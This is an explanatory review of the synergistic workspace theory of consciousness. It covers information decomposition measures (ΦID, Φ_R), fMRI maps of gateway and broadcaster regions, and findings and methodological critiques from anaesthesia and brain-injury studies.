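# The synergistic workspace account of human consciousness by Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano and colleagues

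## Two theories of consciousness and a way to measure integration

The synergistic workspace account proposes that human consciousness depends on a set of brain regions that combine information from many sources, so that together they carry information that none of them carries alone. Andrea Luppi, Pedro Mediano and twelve co-authors, most of them based in Cambridge or London, present the account in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2020 and in the journal eLife in July 2024. Its evidence comes from functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for the activity of neurons.

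The account draws on two older theories. The first, global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), starts from the fact that the brain does much of its work in parallel, in specialised processes such as those for vision, hearing and movement, and that most of this work goes on without awareness. According to GNWT, information becomes conscious when a brain-wide workspace makes it available to many of these processes at once. A driver who consciously sees a red light can brake, mention the light to a passenger or remember it later, because movement, speech and memory all have access to the same information. The workspace has to combine information from different sources before it can broadcast the result, so under GNWT integration is necessary for conscious experience but not sufficient without the broadcast.

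The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi founded integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is identical with integrated information. A system has integrated information to the extent that the whole generates information beyond what its parts generate separately. According to IIT, any system that integrates information is conscious, whatever its architecture and whatever it is made of.

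Luppi and colleagues regard the two theories as complementary. In their proposal, some regions gather information, the workspace integrates it, and other regions distribute the result. Integration in the sense of IIT becomes the middle stage of a process that otherwise looks like GNWT. A strict follower of IIT would probably reject this, since someone who identifies consciousness with integration cannot also treat integration as one stage among three. Luppi and colleagues avoid the conflict by using integrated information as a marker of consciousness, without assuming that the two are the same.

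### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

To look for integration in a brain scan one needs a number, and the number here starts from mutual information. The mutual information I(X;Z) is the amount by which knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Z. If H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, then

I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z).

A fair coin flip X has one bit of entropy. If Z is a copy of X, their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If Z is a flip of a separate fair coin, their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits.

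With two sources, X and Y, the total I(X,Y;Z) can hide quite different situations. Partial information decomposition, a framework that Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, splits it into four parts:

I(X,Y;Z) = redundancy + unique information of X + unique information of Y + synergy.

Luppi and colleagues use the example of two eyes to explain the three kinds of information. If you close one eye, you still see most of the scene, because both eyes carry that information; it is redundant. Whatever only the closed eye could see, such as the far edge of the visual field on its side, is unique to that eye. You also lose stereoscopic depth, which is synergistic because it comes from comparing the two images and neither eye supplies it alone. Two fair coins and a target Z that records whether they landed differently give an example of pure synergy. Either coin alone gives zero bits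 about Z, but both together give one bit.

Real data are rarely so clean, and standard information theory gives only three equations for the four unknowns. One equation gives the total information, and the other two give the information from each source individually, which is the redundancy plus that source's unique information. Barrett (2014) points out in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* that these equations determine synergy minus redundancy but neither quantity alone. To separate them, researchers have to add a definition, and they have proposed many.

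### Splitting the past and the future

When a person lies in a scanner with no task, there is no obvious target Z, so Luppi and colleagues use the brain's own next state as the target. Suppose two regions have signals X and Y at one moment, and X′ and Y′ a short time later. The time-delayed mutual information I(X,Y;X′,Y′) measures how well the pair's present state predicts its next state.

Partial information decomposition can split this total by source, but it treats X′ and Y′ as a single target, so it shows where information comes from but not where it goes. Integrated Information Decomposition (ΦID) splits both ends. *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025), the current statement of the method, pairs each of the four kinds of information in the past with each of the four in the future, which gives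 16 components, or "atoms". Information unique to X that becomes unique to Y′ is transfer. Red→Red is information that both signals carry before and after, and Syn→Syn is information that only the pair as a whole carries at both times. To calculate the sizes of the 16 atoms, standard theory and a definition of redundancy for a single target, as in partial information decomposition, provide only 15 equations. ΦID therefore needs a second definition, for the redundancy that both signals carry before and after.

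The eLife paper relies on four formulas:

Red = min{ I(X;X′), I(X;Y′), I(Y;X′), I(Y;Y′) }

Syn = I(X,Y;X′,Y′) − max{ I(X;X′,Y′), I(Y;X′,Y′) }

Φ = I(X,Y;X′,Y′) − I(X;X′) − I(Y;Y′)

Φ_R = Φ + Red

There are four ways to pair one signal's past with one signal's future, and redundancy is the smallest amount of information that any of these pasts provides about its paired future. Synergy is the information that both pasts together provide about the pair's future, beyond what the better single predictor provides. Φ, the "whole-minus-sum" measure, is the total information the pair's past provides about its future, minus what each signal's past provides about its own future. Φ_R, the revised version, adds the redundancy back.

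Two small systems show the reason for adding redundancy back. Suppose two on/off units are always in the same state, which is on or off with equal probability and never changes. The pair's present state predicts its next state perfectly, which gives 1 bit of information. Each unit's present state also gives 1 bit about its own next state, so Φ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. Either unit's present state gives 1 bit about either unit's next state, so Red = 1 bit and Φ_R = −1 + 1 = 0.

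Now suppose two units flip at random at every step, except that their parity persists. If the number of units that are on is even, it stays even, and if it is odd, it stays odd. Neither unit's state helps predict its own future or the other's. The state of the pair predicts one bit, the parity. Φ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and since Red = 0, Φ_R is also 1 bit.

The second result is what a measure of integration should give. The first result, a negative Φ, is hard to interpret because it is unclear what a "negatively integrated" system would be, let alone an organism with negative consciousness. Critics had taken such values as a reason to discard Φ. ΦID shows that the problem is double subtraction. The identical units share a single bit of information, and Φ subtracts it twice, once for each unit. Φ is the sum of nine atoms (seven with synergy at one or both ends, and two of transfer) minus Red→Red.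 Adding Red→Red back corrects the double subtraction, and Luppi and colleagues cite a proof that the result can never be negative.

The difference matters in less artificial systems too. Mediano and colleagues simulated two coupled signals and made the noise in both more and more alike. Φ sank below zero, while Φ_R fell towards zero and stayed positive. They also ran a model of the whole brain at different strengths of coupling between regions. Around the strength at which the model best fits scans of awake people, Φ turned sharply negative and Φ_R peaked. (In the scans of unconscious people, too, only Φ_R showed the fall that the authors had predicted.)

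Φ_R measures more than synergy. The table adds two systems that Mediano and colleagues use to make this point and lists the values of the four formulas for each, in bits.

| System of two on/off units | Φ | Red | Φ_R | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical units that never change | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random units whose parity persists | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One unit takes the other's previous state; the other is random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
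| One unit turns on exactly when the two differed; the other is random | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the third system, information only moves from one unit to the other, yet Φ_R is as high as in the parity system. A drop in Φ_R between two brain regions could therefore mean less synergy, less transfer or both.

The fourth system exposes a mismatch between the eLife paper's description of synergy and its formula. Luppi and colleagues write that their synergy values represent "persistent synergy", information that two regions carry synergistically throughout, which is the single atom Syn→Syn. But the printed formula for Syn measures all the synergy that the past holds about the joint future, whatever form that information takes there. By the rule in the appendix to the ΦID preprint, *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues,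 2021), this is the sum of four atoms: Syn→Red, the two versions of Syn→Un, and Syn→Syn. In the fourth system, the synergy of the past ends up in one unit, so persistent synergy is zero, yet the printed formula gives 1 bit. The formula for redundancy does match its description. The article doesn't make clear which synergy quantity Luppi and colleagues computed, but readers can find out from their released code.

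### Which version of IIT

The Φ in these formulas comes from IIT 2.0, which David Balduzzi and Giulio Tononi published in 2008 and Adam Barrett and Anil Seth adapted to recorded signals in 2011. Luppi and colleagues did not use IIT 3.0 because its measure is intractable for anything larger than a small set of logic gates and is not well defined for every system. The current version, IIT 4.0, starts from one particular state of a system, finds the past state and the future state to which that state has the strongest causal link, and measures how much of each link is lost when one cuts the system into parts. The Φ of the workspace paper is instead an average over all states. It is also calculated from observed statistics, which show how well the past predicts the future but not what would happen if someone intervened.

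These versions can give very different scores for the same system. Griffith (2026), in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy*, computed the integration scores of several versions for pairs of simple logic gates. When one unit computes AND and the other computes OR, the average score is 0.877 in the 2008 version, 1.623 in the 2014 version and 0 in the 2023 version. In all three versions, two units that swap states score 2, the highest possible mutual information for such a pair. A 2025 revision gives both pairs 0 because it is designed to give 0 to every deterministic system.

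Griffith thinks that swapping should not count as integration. He imagines a brain made of two identical hemispheres that only copy their states back and forth, and doubts that it would have a single conscious experience, because the information never comes together anywhere. His own synergy-based measure gives the swapping pair zero, whereas Φ_R gives it 2 bits, all of them transfer. The revised measure still agrees with the older IIT in this case, which is a little surprising because the theory is named after synergy.

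The two also differ in scale. IIT assigns integrated information to a whole system, whereas the eLife paper computes it for two regions at a time. Its authors acknowledge that a collection of pairwise values is not the integrated information of the brain.

### Is there a right way to decompose information?

The mathematics leaves the definition of redundancy open. The formulas for Red and Syn use the minimum mutual information rule, which sets the redundancy of two sources equal to the information that the less informative source gives about the target. Synergy is then the extra information that the weaker source adds once the stronger is known. The rule is easy to compute, but it has the odd consequence, which Barrett notes, that the weaker source never has any unique information.

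Recent results make it unlikely that theorists will ever find a rule that keeps everything people like about ordinary mutual information. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that no decomposition can satisfy three requirements together: no component is ever negative, relabelling outcomes changes nothing, and information about a composite target adds up when one takes its parts in turn (the chain rule).

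Their proof uses only two fair coins, A and B. P records whether the coins differ, and the target consists of A and P together. The question is how much redundant information the coins give about the target.

- Begin with A. Coin B gives no information about A, so the coins share nothing. Once one knows A, coin A has nothing left to add about P, so they share nothing there either. The redundancy is 0.
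- Begin with P. Neither coin alone gives any information about P. But once one knows P, each coin reveals A completely, so they share 1 bit.

The target is the same both times, with its components in a different order, so no measure can satisfy all three requirements. The minimum rule never gives a negative component for two sources and does not depend on labels, so it must violate the chain rule. It gives 1 bit when applied to the whole target, but 0 when applied step by step from A.

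The problem is worse with three or more sources. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) restates a known case in which the sources are two coins and their parity, and the target is all three together. The total information is 2 bits, but the decomposition contains three atoms of 1 bit each. Changing which atoms are added up fixes this case but not the general one. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) constructs two systems with identical atoms but different totals, so no fixed rule for adding atoms can be right for both. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) proves the same kind of impossibility.

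The workspace paper takes two regions at a time, so the results for three or more sources do not apply to its analysis, although they would make it harder to extend that analysis to many regions at once. The theorem of Matthias and colleagues does cover two sources, but its proof uses discrete variables, and they leave open whether a rule restricted to continuous signals could avoid its conclusion.

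Luppi and colleagues base their defense on that restriction. They treat the scanner signals as Gaussian, meaning that the values follow a joint bell curve and correlations capture every dependence between them. Two such signals with correlation r share ½ log₂[1/(1 − r²)] bits, about 0.21 bits for a correlation of 0.5. Luppi and colleagues cite evidence that linear Gaussian models describe functional MRI well and that more complex models do no better. They also reply to the critics by arguing that most of the competing decompositions agree with the minimum rule for Gaussian data.

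Under the Gaussian assumption, a purely synergistic system like the parity example is impossible, and one can only approach it as a limit, as *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (2023) notes. Gaussian signals can still have synergy. In one of Barrett's cases, a source that is uncorrelated with the target but correlated with the other source still helps predict the target, because it shows how much of the other source's value is noise. Some Gaussian synergy seems to come from the choice of units. Two uncorrelated sources that each correlate at 0.5 with the target have a net synergy of about 0.085 bits, which vanishes if one measures information as reduction in variance instead.

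The claim of agreement goes back to Barrett, who proved it for decompositions in which redundancy and unique information depend only on how each source relates to the target separately. His proof also requires the target to be a single variable, but the target in the printed synergy formula is a pair, X′ and Y′. *Partial Information Decomposition via Deficiency for Multivariate Gaussians* (Venkatesh and Schamberg, 2021) shows that the agreement can fail for such targets. Its counterexample has a target with two independent components and two sources, each a noisy reading of a different component. The sources share no information, so a well-motivated rival rule classes what each provides as unique, but the minimum rule classes it as redundant because the two amounts happen to be equal.

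As a result, the printed formula can give positive synergy for units that never interact. Suppose two unrelated on/off units each keep their own random state. Together they predict 2 bits about their joint future, and alone they predict 1 bit each, so the formula gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy. Counting only persistent synergy does not fix this. When all 16 atoms are calculated with the minimum rule, Syn→Syn is 2 bits and four other atoms are −1 bit each. The same problem occurs with Gaussian signals. If two unrelated regions have signals that change slowly, so that each predicts its own next value, the formula gives them a synergy equal to the weaker of the two self-predictions. Functional MRI signals do change slowly. How much of the measured synergy between real brain regions comes from this is an empirical question, which the general agreement of decompositions for Gaussian data does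 not answer. Φ_R does not have this problem, because Φ and Red are both zero for the two unrelated units, and so Φ_R is zero too.

In their 2025 paper Mediano and colleagues no longer rely on Barrett's result alone. They accept that some of the properties people want from a rule are incompatible and that no rule is best for every purpose. They compare choosing a rule to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, where one picks a reasonable starting point and then checks whether the conclusions hold with a different one. *Decomposing past and future*, for example, builds ΦID on a redundancy function that treats information as the exclusion of possible configurations. To test their own choice, Mediano and colleagues computed Φ_R in 1,053 sets of recorded and simulated time series, once with the minimum rule and once with a rule called common change in surprisal. The results from the two rules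 had a rank correlation of 0.95.

The correlation is good evidence that Φ_R does not depend strongly on the minimum rule, probably because the rule affects Φ_R only through the term Red. Synergy depends on the rule much more, so the correlation is weaker evidence for a brain map that ranks regions by synergy.

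## Mapping the workspace in healthy brains at rest

To look for a workspace in brain scans, Luppi and colleagues assign a type of information to each stage of their proposed architecture, which they call SAPHIRE, short for "Synergy-Φ-Redundancy". In the gathering stage, specialised modules such as those for vision and movement pass information to gateways, which are workspace regions with synergistic interactions across many modules. All the workspace regions then help integrate the information. Finally, broadcasters distribute the result to the modules. Broadcasting makes copies, so a broadcaster should have redundant interactions across many modules.

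Luppi and colleagues argue that a brain should have several gateways and several broadcasters, because if the workspace had only one entrance and one exit, damage to either would cut it off from the rest of the brain. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why some regions should gather information and others broadcast it. A set of regions that each did both would be just as robust, so evidence for a division of labour has to come from the data.

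### From scans to a map

The scans come from 100 healthy young adults in the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain images. Each person lay in the scanner for about 15 minutes without a task. Luppi and colleagues divided the brain into 454 regions, 400 in the cortex and 54 below it, and averaged the signal within each. They also corrected for how blood flow delays and blurs the signal from neural activity. They then calculated synergy and redundancy for each of the 102,831 pairs of regions.

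To find the workspace, Luppi, Mediano and colleagues added up each region's synergy with all other regions and ranked the regions by this sum, called "strength", from weakest to strongest. They did the same for redundancy, then subtracted each region's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. Regions with a positive score form the synergistic workspace. For example, a region that ranks 300th for synergy and 200th for redundancy scores +100 and is included. Another region may have more synergy, ranking 440th, but if it ranks 450th for redundancy, it scores −10 and is excluded.

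Strength measures how much a region interacts, but gateways and broadcasters are supposed to interact widely. Luppi and colleagues measured this with the participation coefficient:

P = 1 − Σ (κₛ / k)²

Here k is the total strength of a region's links, κₛ is the strength of its links to module s, and the sum runs over all modules. Seven of the modules are well-known networks of the cortex, and the eighth contains all the regions below the cortex. If a region's links are spread evenly over the eight modules, P = 1 − 8 × (1/8)² = 0.875, the highest possible value. If all its links stay within one module, P = 1 − 1 = 0. Luppi and colleagues ranked the workspace regions by this coefficient, once for synergistic and once for redundant links, and again took the difference between the two ranks. They call a region a gateway if the difference is positive and a broadcaster if it is negative.

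The gateways lie mainly in the default mode network. Luppi and colleagues think this network suits the role because its posterior regions relay information between the cortex and the hippocampus, so incoming information and memories can come together there. The broadcasters lie mainly in the executive control network, especially in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. This result is more striking because the lateral prefrontal cortex was already a major broadcaster in GNWT, and the ranking makes no reference to GNWT. But the match is only one of location, since a resting scan can't show a particular piece of information becoming conscious and spreading. Luppi and colleagues acknowledge that rest may exaggerate the role of the default mode network and understate that of the executive control network.

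Luppi and colleagues found a similar map when they used 232 regions instead of 454. The participation coefficients also correlated significantly with those from modules that an algorithm defined from the data. Both checks use the same minimum rule, on which synergy depends heavily, but they cite an independent study that found a similar synergistic architecture by decomposing entropy instead of mutual information.

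Both classifications subtract one rank from another, so the scores always add up to zero. This means the method will find a workspace, and gateways and broadcasters within it, even in random data. Only their locations in the brain count as evidence.

### Synergy, cognition and evolution

The ranking by strength comes from an earlier study of the same 100 people, *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2022). To find out what the ranked regions do, the researchers used NeuroSynth, a tool that pools the results of thousands of published imaging studies. Regions at the redundant end of the ranking were associated with seeing and hearing, and those at the synergistic end with social cognition, memory and cognitive control. Redundancy was about three times as strong within networks as between them, and it was stronger where a nerve tract joins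 two regions directly. This makes sense if regions in the same network process the same information.

The study also compared species. Synergy accounted for 93.7 percent of the total information in humans and 90.1 percent in macaques, while redundancy was about 1 percent in both. The prefrontal cortex, one of the most synergistic parts of the human brain, leaned towards redundancy in macaques. Regions that have expanded most since humans and chimpanzees diverged tended to rank higher for synergy, with a correlation of 0.40. (*Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* adds a possible reason: in artificial networks under simulated evolution, emergent dynamics and predictive performance were correlated. Whether selection acted on brains in this way is speculation.)

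Luppi and colleagues warn that a positive score means only that a region's balance favours synergy relative to other regions, so a workspace region could in principle have more redundancy than synergy. In practice, even the "redundant" regions have far more synergy than redundancy. Between regions of the same network, where redundancy is highest, redundancy averaged 0.087 and synergy averaged 2.41.

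The 2022 study obtained synergy by solving the equations for all 16 ΦID atoms with the minimum rule and keeping Syn→Syn. Under this procedure, any two unrelated signals that predict themselves equally well get a synergy share of 100 percent, as the two unrelated on/off units did. If one predicts itself better than the other, the share is twice the weaker self-prediction divided by the sum of the two. Brain signals in these scans predict themselves very well, because the researchers filtered out every fluctuation with a cycle shorter than about 11 seconds and the scanner took an image every 0.72 seconds. A share of 94 percent is therefore close to what regions that hardly interacted would produce, and it does not show that 94 percent of the brain's information is integrated. The gap of less than four points between humans and macaques could partly reflect how evenly the regions of each brain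 predict themselves. Luppi and colleagues ruled out the choice of filter as an explanation, and their simulations suggest that the slower macaque scanner cannot account for the whole gap.

The map of relative synergy is better supported, because Luppi and colleagues tested it against three kinds of fake data. They shuffled the synergy values among the pairs of regions, and they replaced the synergy ranks with random ones that had the same negative correlation with redundancy. They also scrambled the phases of each region's signal, which preserves how well the signal predicts itself but destroys its relation to other regions' signals. The table lists how strongly each version of the map, and ordinary functional connectivity (the correlation between regions' signals), correlates with other properties of the brain.

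| Property of a region | Real map | Shuffled synergy | Random ranks | Scrambled signals | Ordinary connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion from chimpanzee to human | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Activity of brain genes that changed fast in humans | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.38 |
| Density of synapses, first component | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Density of synapses, second component | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.21 | −0.13 |
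| Sugar use beyond what oxygen use predicts | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Diversity of neurotransmitter receptors | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.54 | −0.16 | −0.52 |

The cortical expansion result and most of the gene result do seem to depend on the real synergy values. For receptors, random ranks do as well as real synergy, and ordinary connectivity does nearly as well with the sign reversed. For the second component of synaptic density, shuffled synergy does slightly better than real synergy. The evolutionary evidence is therefore better than the neurochemical evidence, although Luppi and colleagues present both as support.

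One weakness of the division into gateways and broadcasters is that synergy is nearly uniform across the brain. Synergy averaged 2.41 within networks and 2.47 between them, and the synergy network's modularity, a measure of how far it separates into groups, was 0.003, against 0.29 for redundancy. In a perfectly uniform network, all regions would have almost the same participation coefficient. Ranking the regions spreads even small differences over the full range. A region may therefore count as a gateway largely because its redundant links are confined to a few modules, rather than because it gathers information from unusually many.

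### Direction

The words "gateway" and "broadcaster" imply that information flows into or out of the workspace. One of eLife's reviewers objected that the measures have no direction, since the synergy of region X with region Y is the same as that of Y with X. If X is a gateway and Y is not, the pasts of X and Y together should help predict X's future, but not necessarily Y's. Luppi and colleagues kept the measures and replied that they look forward to an account that covers both the type and direction of information, especially with recordings that have better time resolution.

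ΦID already has components better suited to measuring gathering and broadcasting. Syn→Un is information that only the two regions together carry at first but one region alone carries later, which is close to what "gathering" means. Un→Red is information that starts in one region and ends up in both, as in a broadcast. The map's measure of redundancy is Red→Red, information that both regions have from the start, which a shared input could produce without either region sending the other anything.

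In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) mapped the workspace using the direction of information flow between regions. They used scans of 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project, at rest and during seven tasks. For each pair of regions, they measured how much one region's past improves prediction of the other's future, beyond what the other's own past provides. They then looked for a "functional rich club", a set of regions with dense connections to each other, high inflow and low outflow. They counted only regions that belonged to the club in all eight conditions as the workspace.

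Eight of 80 regions qualified: the left precuneus, the left posterior cingulate cortex, the isthmus of the cingulate on both sides, the right hippocampus, the right amygdala, the left putamen and the left nucleus accumbens. The precuneus and posterior cingulate belong to the default mode network, so the map partly matches SAPHIRE's gateways. No part of the lateral prefrontal cortex qualified, even when Deco and colleagues required membership in only four conditions.

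This does not refute the claim about broadcasters, because a search for regions with low outflow will miss any region that mainly sends information out. But the directed measure does not support the claim either, since outflow was highest in sensory regions, with a similar pattern at rest and in the tasks. Functional MRI may be too slow to show whether the claim is true, because the sudden surge of activity that makes information widely available in GNWT takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds. Luppi and colleagues regard the two maps as complementary, since Deco and colleagues focus on cognition and measure direction, whereas their own work focuses on consciousness and distinguishes types of information.

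A simulation by Deco and colleagues also bears on whether the workspace has a single point of failure. In their computer model of the resting brain, removing four members of the rich club disrupted the flow of information no more than removing four other regions, but removing five members disrupted it more than removing five others. A workspace with several entrances and exits should tolerate some damage in this way. The flows in the model matched the measured flows only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.6.

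### Pairs and larger groups

The same reviewer questioned whether an analysis of pairs can reveal a workspace, since one would expect many of its regions to process information together. Luppi and colleagues replied that each calculation involves four variables, the past and future of both regions, and that their test for changes in unconscious people treats the affected links as a single connected network. Both points are correct, but neither answers the objection. Suppose three on/off units flip at random, except that their parity (whether an odd or even number are on) stays the same. Any two of them look completely random, so an analysis of pairs finds no synergy, although the three together predict one bit about their future. And a connected network can consist entirely of links that each involve only two regions. Some of the disagreement may be verbal, since subfields of neuroscience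 define a "higher-order interaction" differently, as *Higher-Order Interactions in Brain Connectomics* (2025) notes.

Newer methods can handle larger groups. Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues (2025), in *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems*, start from the total information that a group's past provides about its future. They subtract the smallest total compatible with the relations between each part's past and each part's future. The remainder is information that these relations cannot explain. In a test system where each part predicts only itself, the result was close to zero, so the measure avoids the spurious synergy that the minimum rule gives unrelated signals. Liardi and colleagues applied it to groups of 2 to 11 probes in the brains of mice doing a visual task. The value was highest when the mice chose correctly and lowest when they watched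 passively, and the effects were stronger in larger groups. Their analysis of a macaque brain still averages over pairs.

Group size can also affect which regions look synergistic. In *Functional Correspondences in the Human and Marmoset Visual Cortex During Movie Watching* (2025), the hubs of synergy for groups of three regions included early visual areas such as V1 and V2. For groups of four, they shifted to higher-level areas in both species, while the hubs of redundancy did not move. The analysis covers only the visual cortex, but it gives a reason to doubt that a ranking based on pairs would hold for larger groups. *High-Order Triadic Functional Connectivity in the Brain and Beyond* (2026) extends the study of triplets to large-scale brain networks. It reports that higher-order interactions capture more information than pairwise ones and can distinguish rest from a task.

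None of these studies sorts regions into gateways and broadcasters. The SAPHIRE analysis used the participation coefficient, which is defined for links between two regions. To repeat the analysis with larger groups of regions, researchers would need a new measure of synergy, and they would first have to decide what makes a region a gateway when the synergy belongs to a whole group.

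## What changes under anaesthesia and after brain injury

The map of gateways and broadcasters is based only on scans of awake people, so it can't show on its own that consciousness depends on the workspace. Luppi and colleagues therefore studied people who had lost consciousness through the anaesthetic propofol or through severe brain injury. Propofol slows breathing and injury destroys tissue, and either effect could alter a brain scan without being related to consciousness. A change that appears in both groups, and disappears when the anaesthetised people wake up, is more likely to be related to consciousness.

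### The volunteers and the patients

In 2014, researchers in London, Ontario recruited 19 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 40 for the propofol scans. They excluded three because of equipment failures and problems with anaesthesia in the scanner, leaving 16. (The main text of the eLife paper gives 15, without explanation.) They scanned the volunteers with their eyes closed for eight minutes each while awake, under propofol, and after recovery, which came about 11 minutes after the propofol stopped. Two anaesthesiologists and a nurse raised the dose in steps until the volunteers no longer responded to speech or to two simple tasks.

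The 71 patients, all with a chronic disorder of consciousness, came from long-term care centres to Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge between 2010 and 2015. The researchers excluded patients who had damage to more than a third of one hemisphere, who moved too much in the scanner, or whose scans the software could not align with a standard brain. That left 22 patients, on average 13 months after their injury. This selection makes the scans easier to compare, but it means the results may not hold for the most badly damaged brains.

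Luppi and colleagues calculated Φ_R, the revised measure of integrated information, for each pair of the 454 brain regions. They then compared patients with awake volunteers, and volunteers under propofol with the same people before the drug and, separately, after recovery.

With more than 100,000 pairs of regions, thousands will differ by chance, so Luppi and colleagues used the network-based statistic. They kept only the links whose difference exceeded a threshold (an F-score of 9, where F compares the size of a difference with the ordinary variation in the data) and found the connected networks that these links formed. They then shuffled the data many times to see how large such networks get by chance. This method can show that a network of links changed, but not that each link in it did.

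A second test looks for changes common to all three comparisons. It gives each link the smallest of its three F-scores, so a link scores highly only if it changed in every comparison. The test estimates what scores would arise by chance by shuffling one randomly chosen dataset and leaving the others intact. Shuffling all of them would make the threshold too low, because a link with strong effects in only two comparisons could still pass it.

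### What fell and what rose

Each comparison showed widespread increases and decreases, but the decreases they had in common were much more concentrated. These were in links between the precuneus, the medial prefrontal cortex, the inferior parietal cortex and parts of the left temporal lobe, all within the default mode network. All these regions were gateways on the map from the Human Connectome Project, and many of the weakened links ran between the front and the back of the brain. Luppi and colleagues conclude that when people lose consciousness, the gateways to the workspace stop integrating information properly.

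The map came from different people, so this match is not circular. But most gateways lie in the default mode network, so finding that gateways lost integration is almost the same here as finding that the default mode network did. The latter was already known from the same scans. In *Consciousness-specific dynamic interactions of brain integration and functional diversity*, Luppi, Craig and colleagues (2019) used plain correlations between signals and found weaker overall connectivity in the precuneus and the left angular gyrus, in both the patients and the anaesthetised volunteers. Links from these regions to the frontal parts of the default mode network had weakened too. The eLife paper's claim that standard functional connectivity could not have captured its insights therefore seems too strong, at least for the main anatomical result.

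In other links, Φ_R rose when people lost consciousness and returned to normal when they recovered. Many of these links involved the lateral prefrontal cortex, which contains the broadcasters and is where GNWT would most strongly predict a loss. Luppi and colleagues call this rise paradoxical. They suggest that different parts of the workspace may contribute to consciousness in different ways, and they mention compensation as a possibility without pursuing it. The rises were also less robust than the falls. When they repeated the analysis with 232 regions, a stricter threshold of 12 or a different measure of network size, the falls in the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus remained, but no region showed a rise every time.

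Falls in integration outweighed rises. The F-scores of the shared links add up to −25.37 when falls are counted as negative. If each of these links had to pass the threshold of 9, the net difference is equivalent to fewer than three links at the threshold. "Integration falls" is therefore a fair summary for the default mode network, but it somewhat overstates the pattern as a whole.

The older Φ showed no shared falls at all, only shared rises. Luppi and colleagues take this as evidence that Φ_R is the better measure, which is reasonable given the known flaw in Φ, although it does assume that a good measure ought to fall. The contrast also contains a clue about what happened. Φ is Φ_R minus redundancy, so if Φ_R falls on a link and Φ does not, redundancy must have fallen by at least as much. The default mode regions seem to have lost shared information as well as integrated information, which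 fits the weaker correlations of 2019. (A missing significant result is not proof of no change, so this is only a suggestion.)

An eLife reviewer pointed out that the maps of anaesthesia minus wakefulness showed mostly decreases in Φ_R, whereas those of anaesthesia minus recovery showed mostly increases, even though people are awake in both baselines. The reviewer asked whether Luppi and colleagues had reversed the second subtraction. The published caption still describes it as anaesthesia minus recovery. If that is correct, many links had less Φ_R after recovery than under propofol, and only the shared links behaved as the theory predicts. Readers can check this in the released source data.

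### Who was unconscious, and compared with whom?

The awake volunteers also served as the patients' controls. This gives both groups a common baseline, as Luppi and colleagues argued in 2019, but it makes the comparisons less independent than they look. If the awake scans had, by chance, unusually high Φ_R on some link, both the patients and the anaesthetised volunteers would appear to have lost Φ_R there. The third comparison avoids this problem because it uses the recovery scans instead of the awake ones, though it does reuse the propofol scans.

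The patients and their controls also differed in many other ways. They were scanned in different countries, on the same model of scanner but with different slice thicknesses and scan lengths. The patients were aged 17 to 70, stayed on their medication, and had scans that needed extra processing. For the volunteers, the main worry is carbon dioxide, which can build up when propofol weakens breathing and which nobody measured. The 2019 paper's defence is that none of these problems affects both groups, so none can easily explain a shared result. This is a good argument and the main strength of the design, but it can't rule out things the two groups share besides unconsciousness, such as low arousal or the absence of deliberate thought.

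It is also unclear how many of these people were unconscious. The patient table in the 2019 paper lists 10 unresponsive patients and 12 in a minimally conscious state, which doctors diagnose when a patient shows occasional signs of awareness. More than half of the "unconscious" patients therefore probably had some consciousness. Some of the unresponsive patients may have had some too, since misdiagnosis is fairly common.

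If Φ_R tracks consciousness, it should be lower in the unresponsive patients than in the minimally conscious ones, but the eLife paper doesn't report that comparison. The 2019 study incidentally made a similar one. It compared 10 patients with traumatic injuries, nine of them minimally conscious, with 12 others, nine of them unresponsive. None of its measures of connectivity and entropy differed significantly between the groups. The groups were small and the measures did not include Φ_R, but markers of consciousness would ideally differ between two such groups.

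It is also unclear whether the volunteers were all unconscious. At their level of sedation they could still be roused by physical stimulation, and up to 27 percent of people report dreaming under anaesthesia. According to the 2019 paper, the brain keeps responding to outside stimuli below a propofol concentration of about 2.7 micrograms per millilitre. The volunteers' estimated concentration at the drug's site of action averaged 2.48 micrograms per millilitre. Luppi and colleagues think it plausible that the volunteers reached the point where the brain stops responding, but they had no EEG to confirm it. They admit that some volunteers may have been conscious but cut off from the world, and that this might explain the rises in Φ_R.

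Another of eLife's reviewers doubted that functional MRI is suitable for measuring integration. Synergy has a fairly clear meaning for a single neuron, which combines inputs from several others and changes its firing. An fMRI signal reduces the activity of millions of neurons to one number, from inactive to active. Luppi and colleagues replied that they use Φ_R only as a large-scale indicator with an empirical relation to consciousness, not as its cause or equivalent, much as others use the entropy of brain signals. The reply is sensible, but it makes a more modest claim, because an indicator can be useful without revealing how consciousness works.

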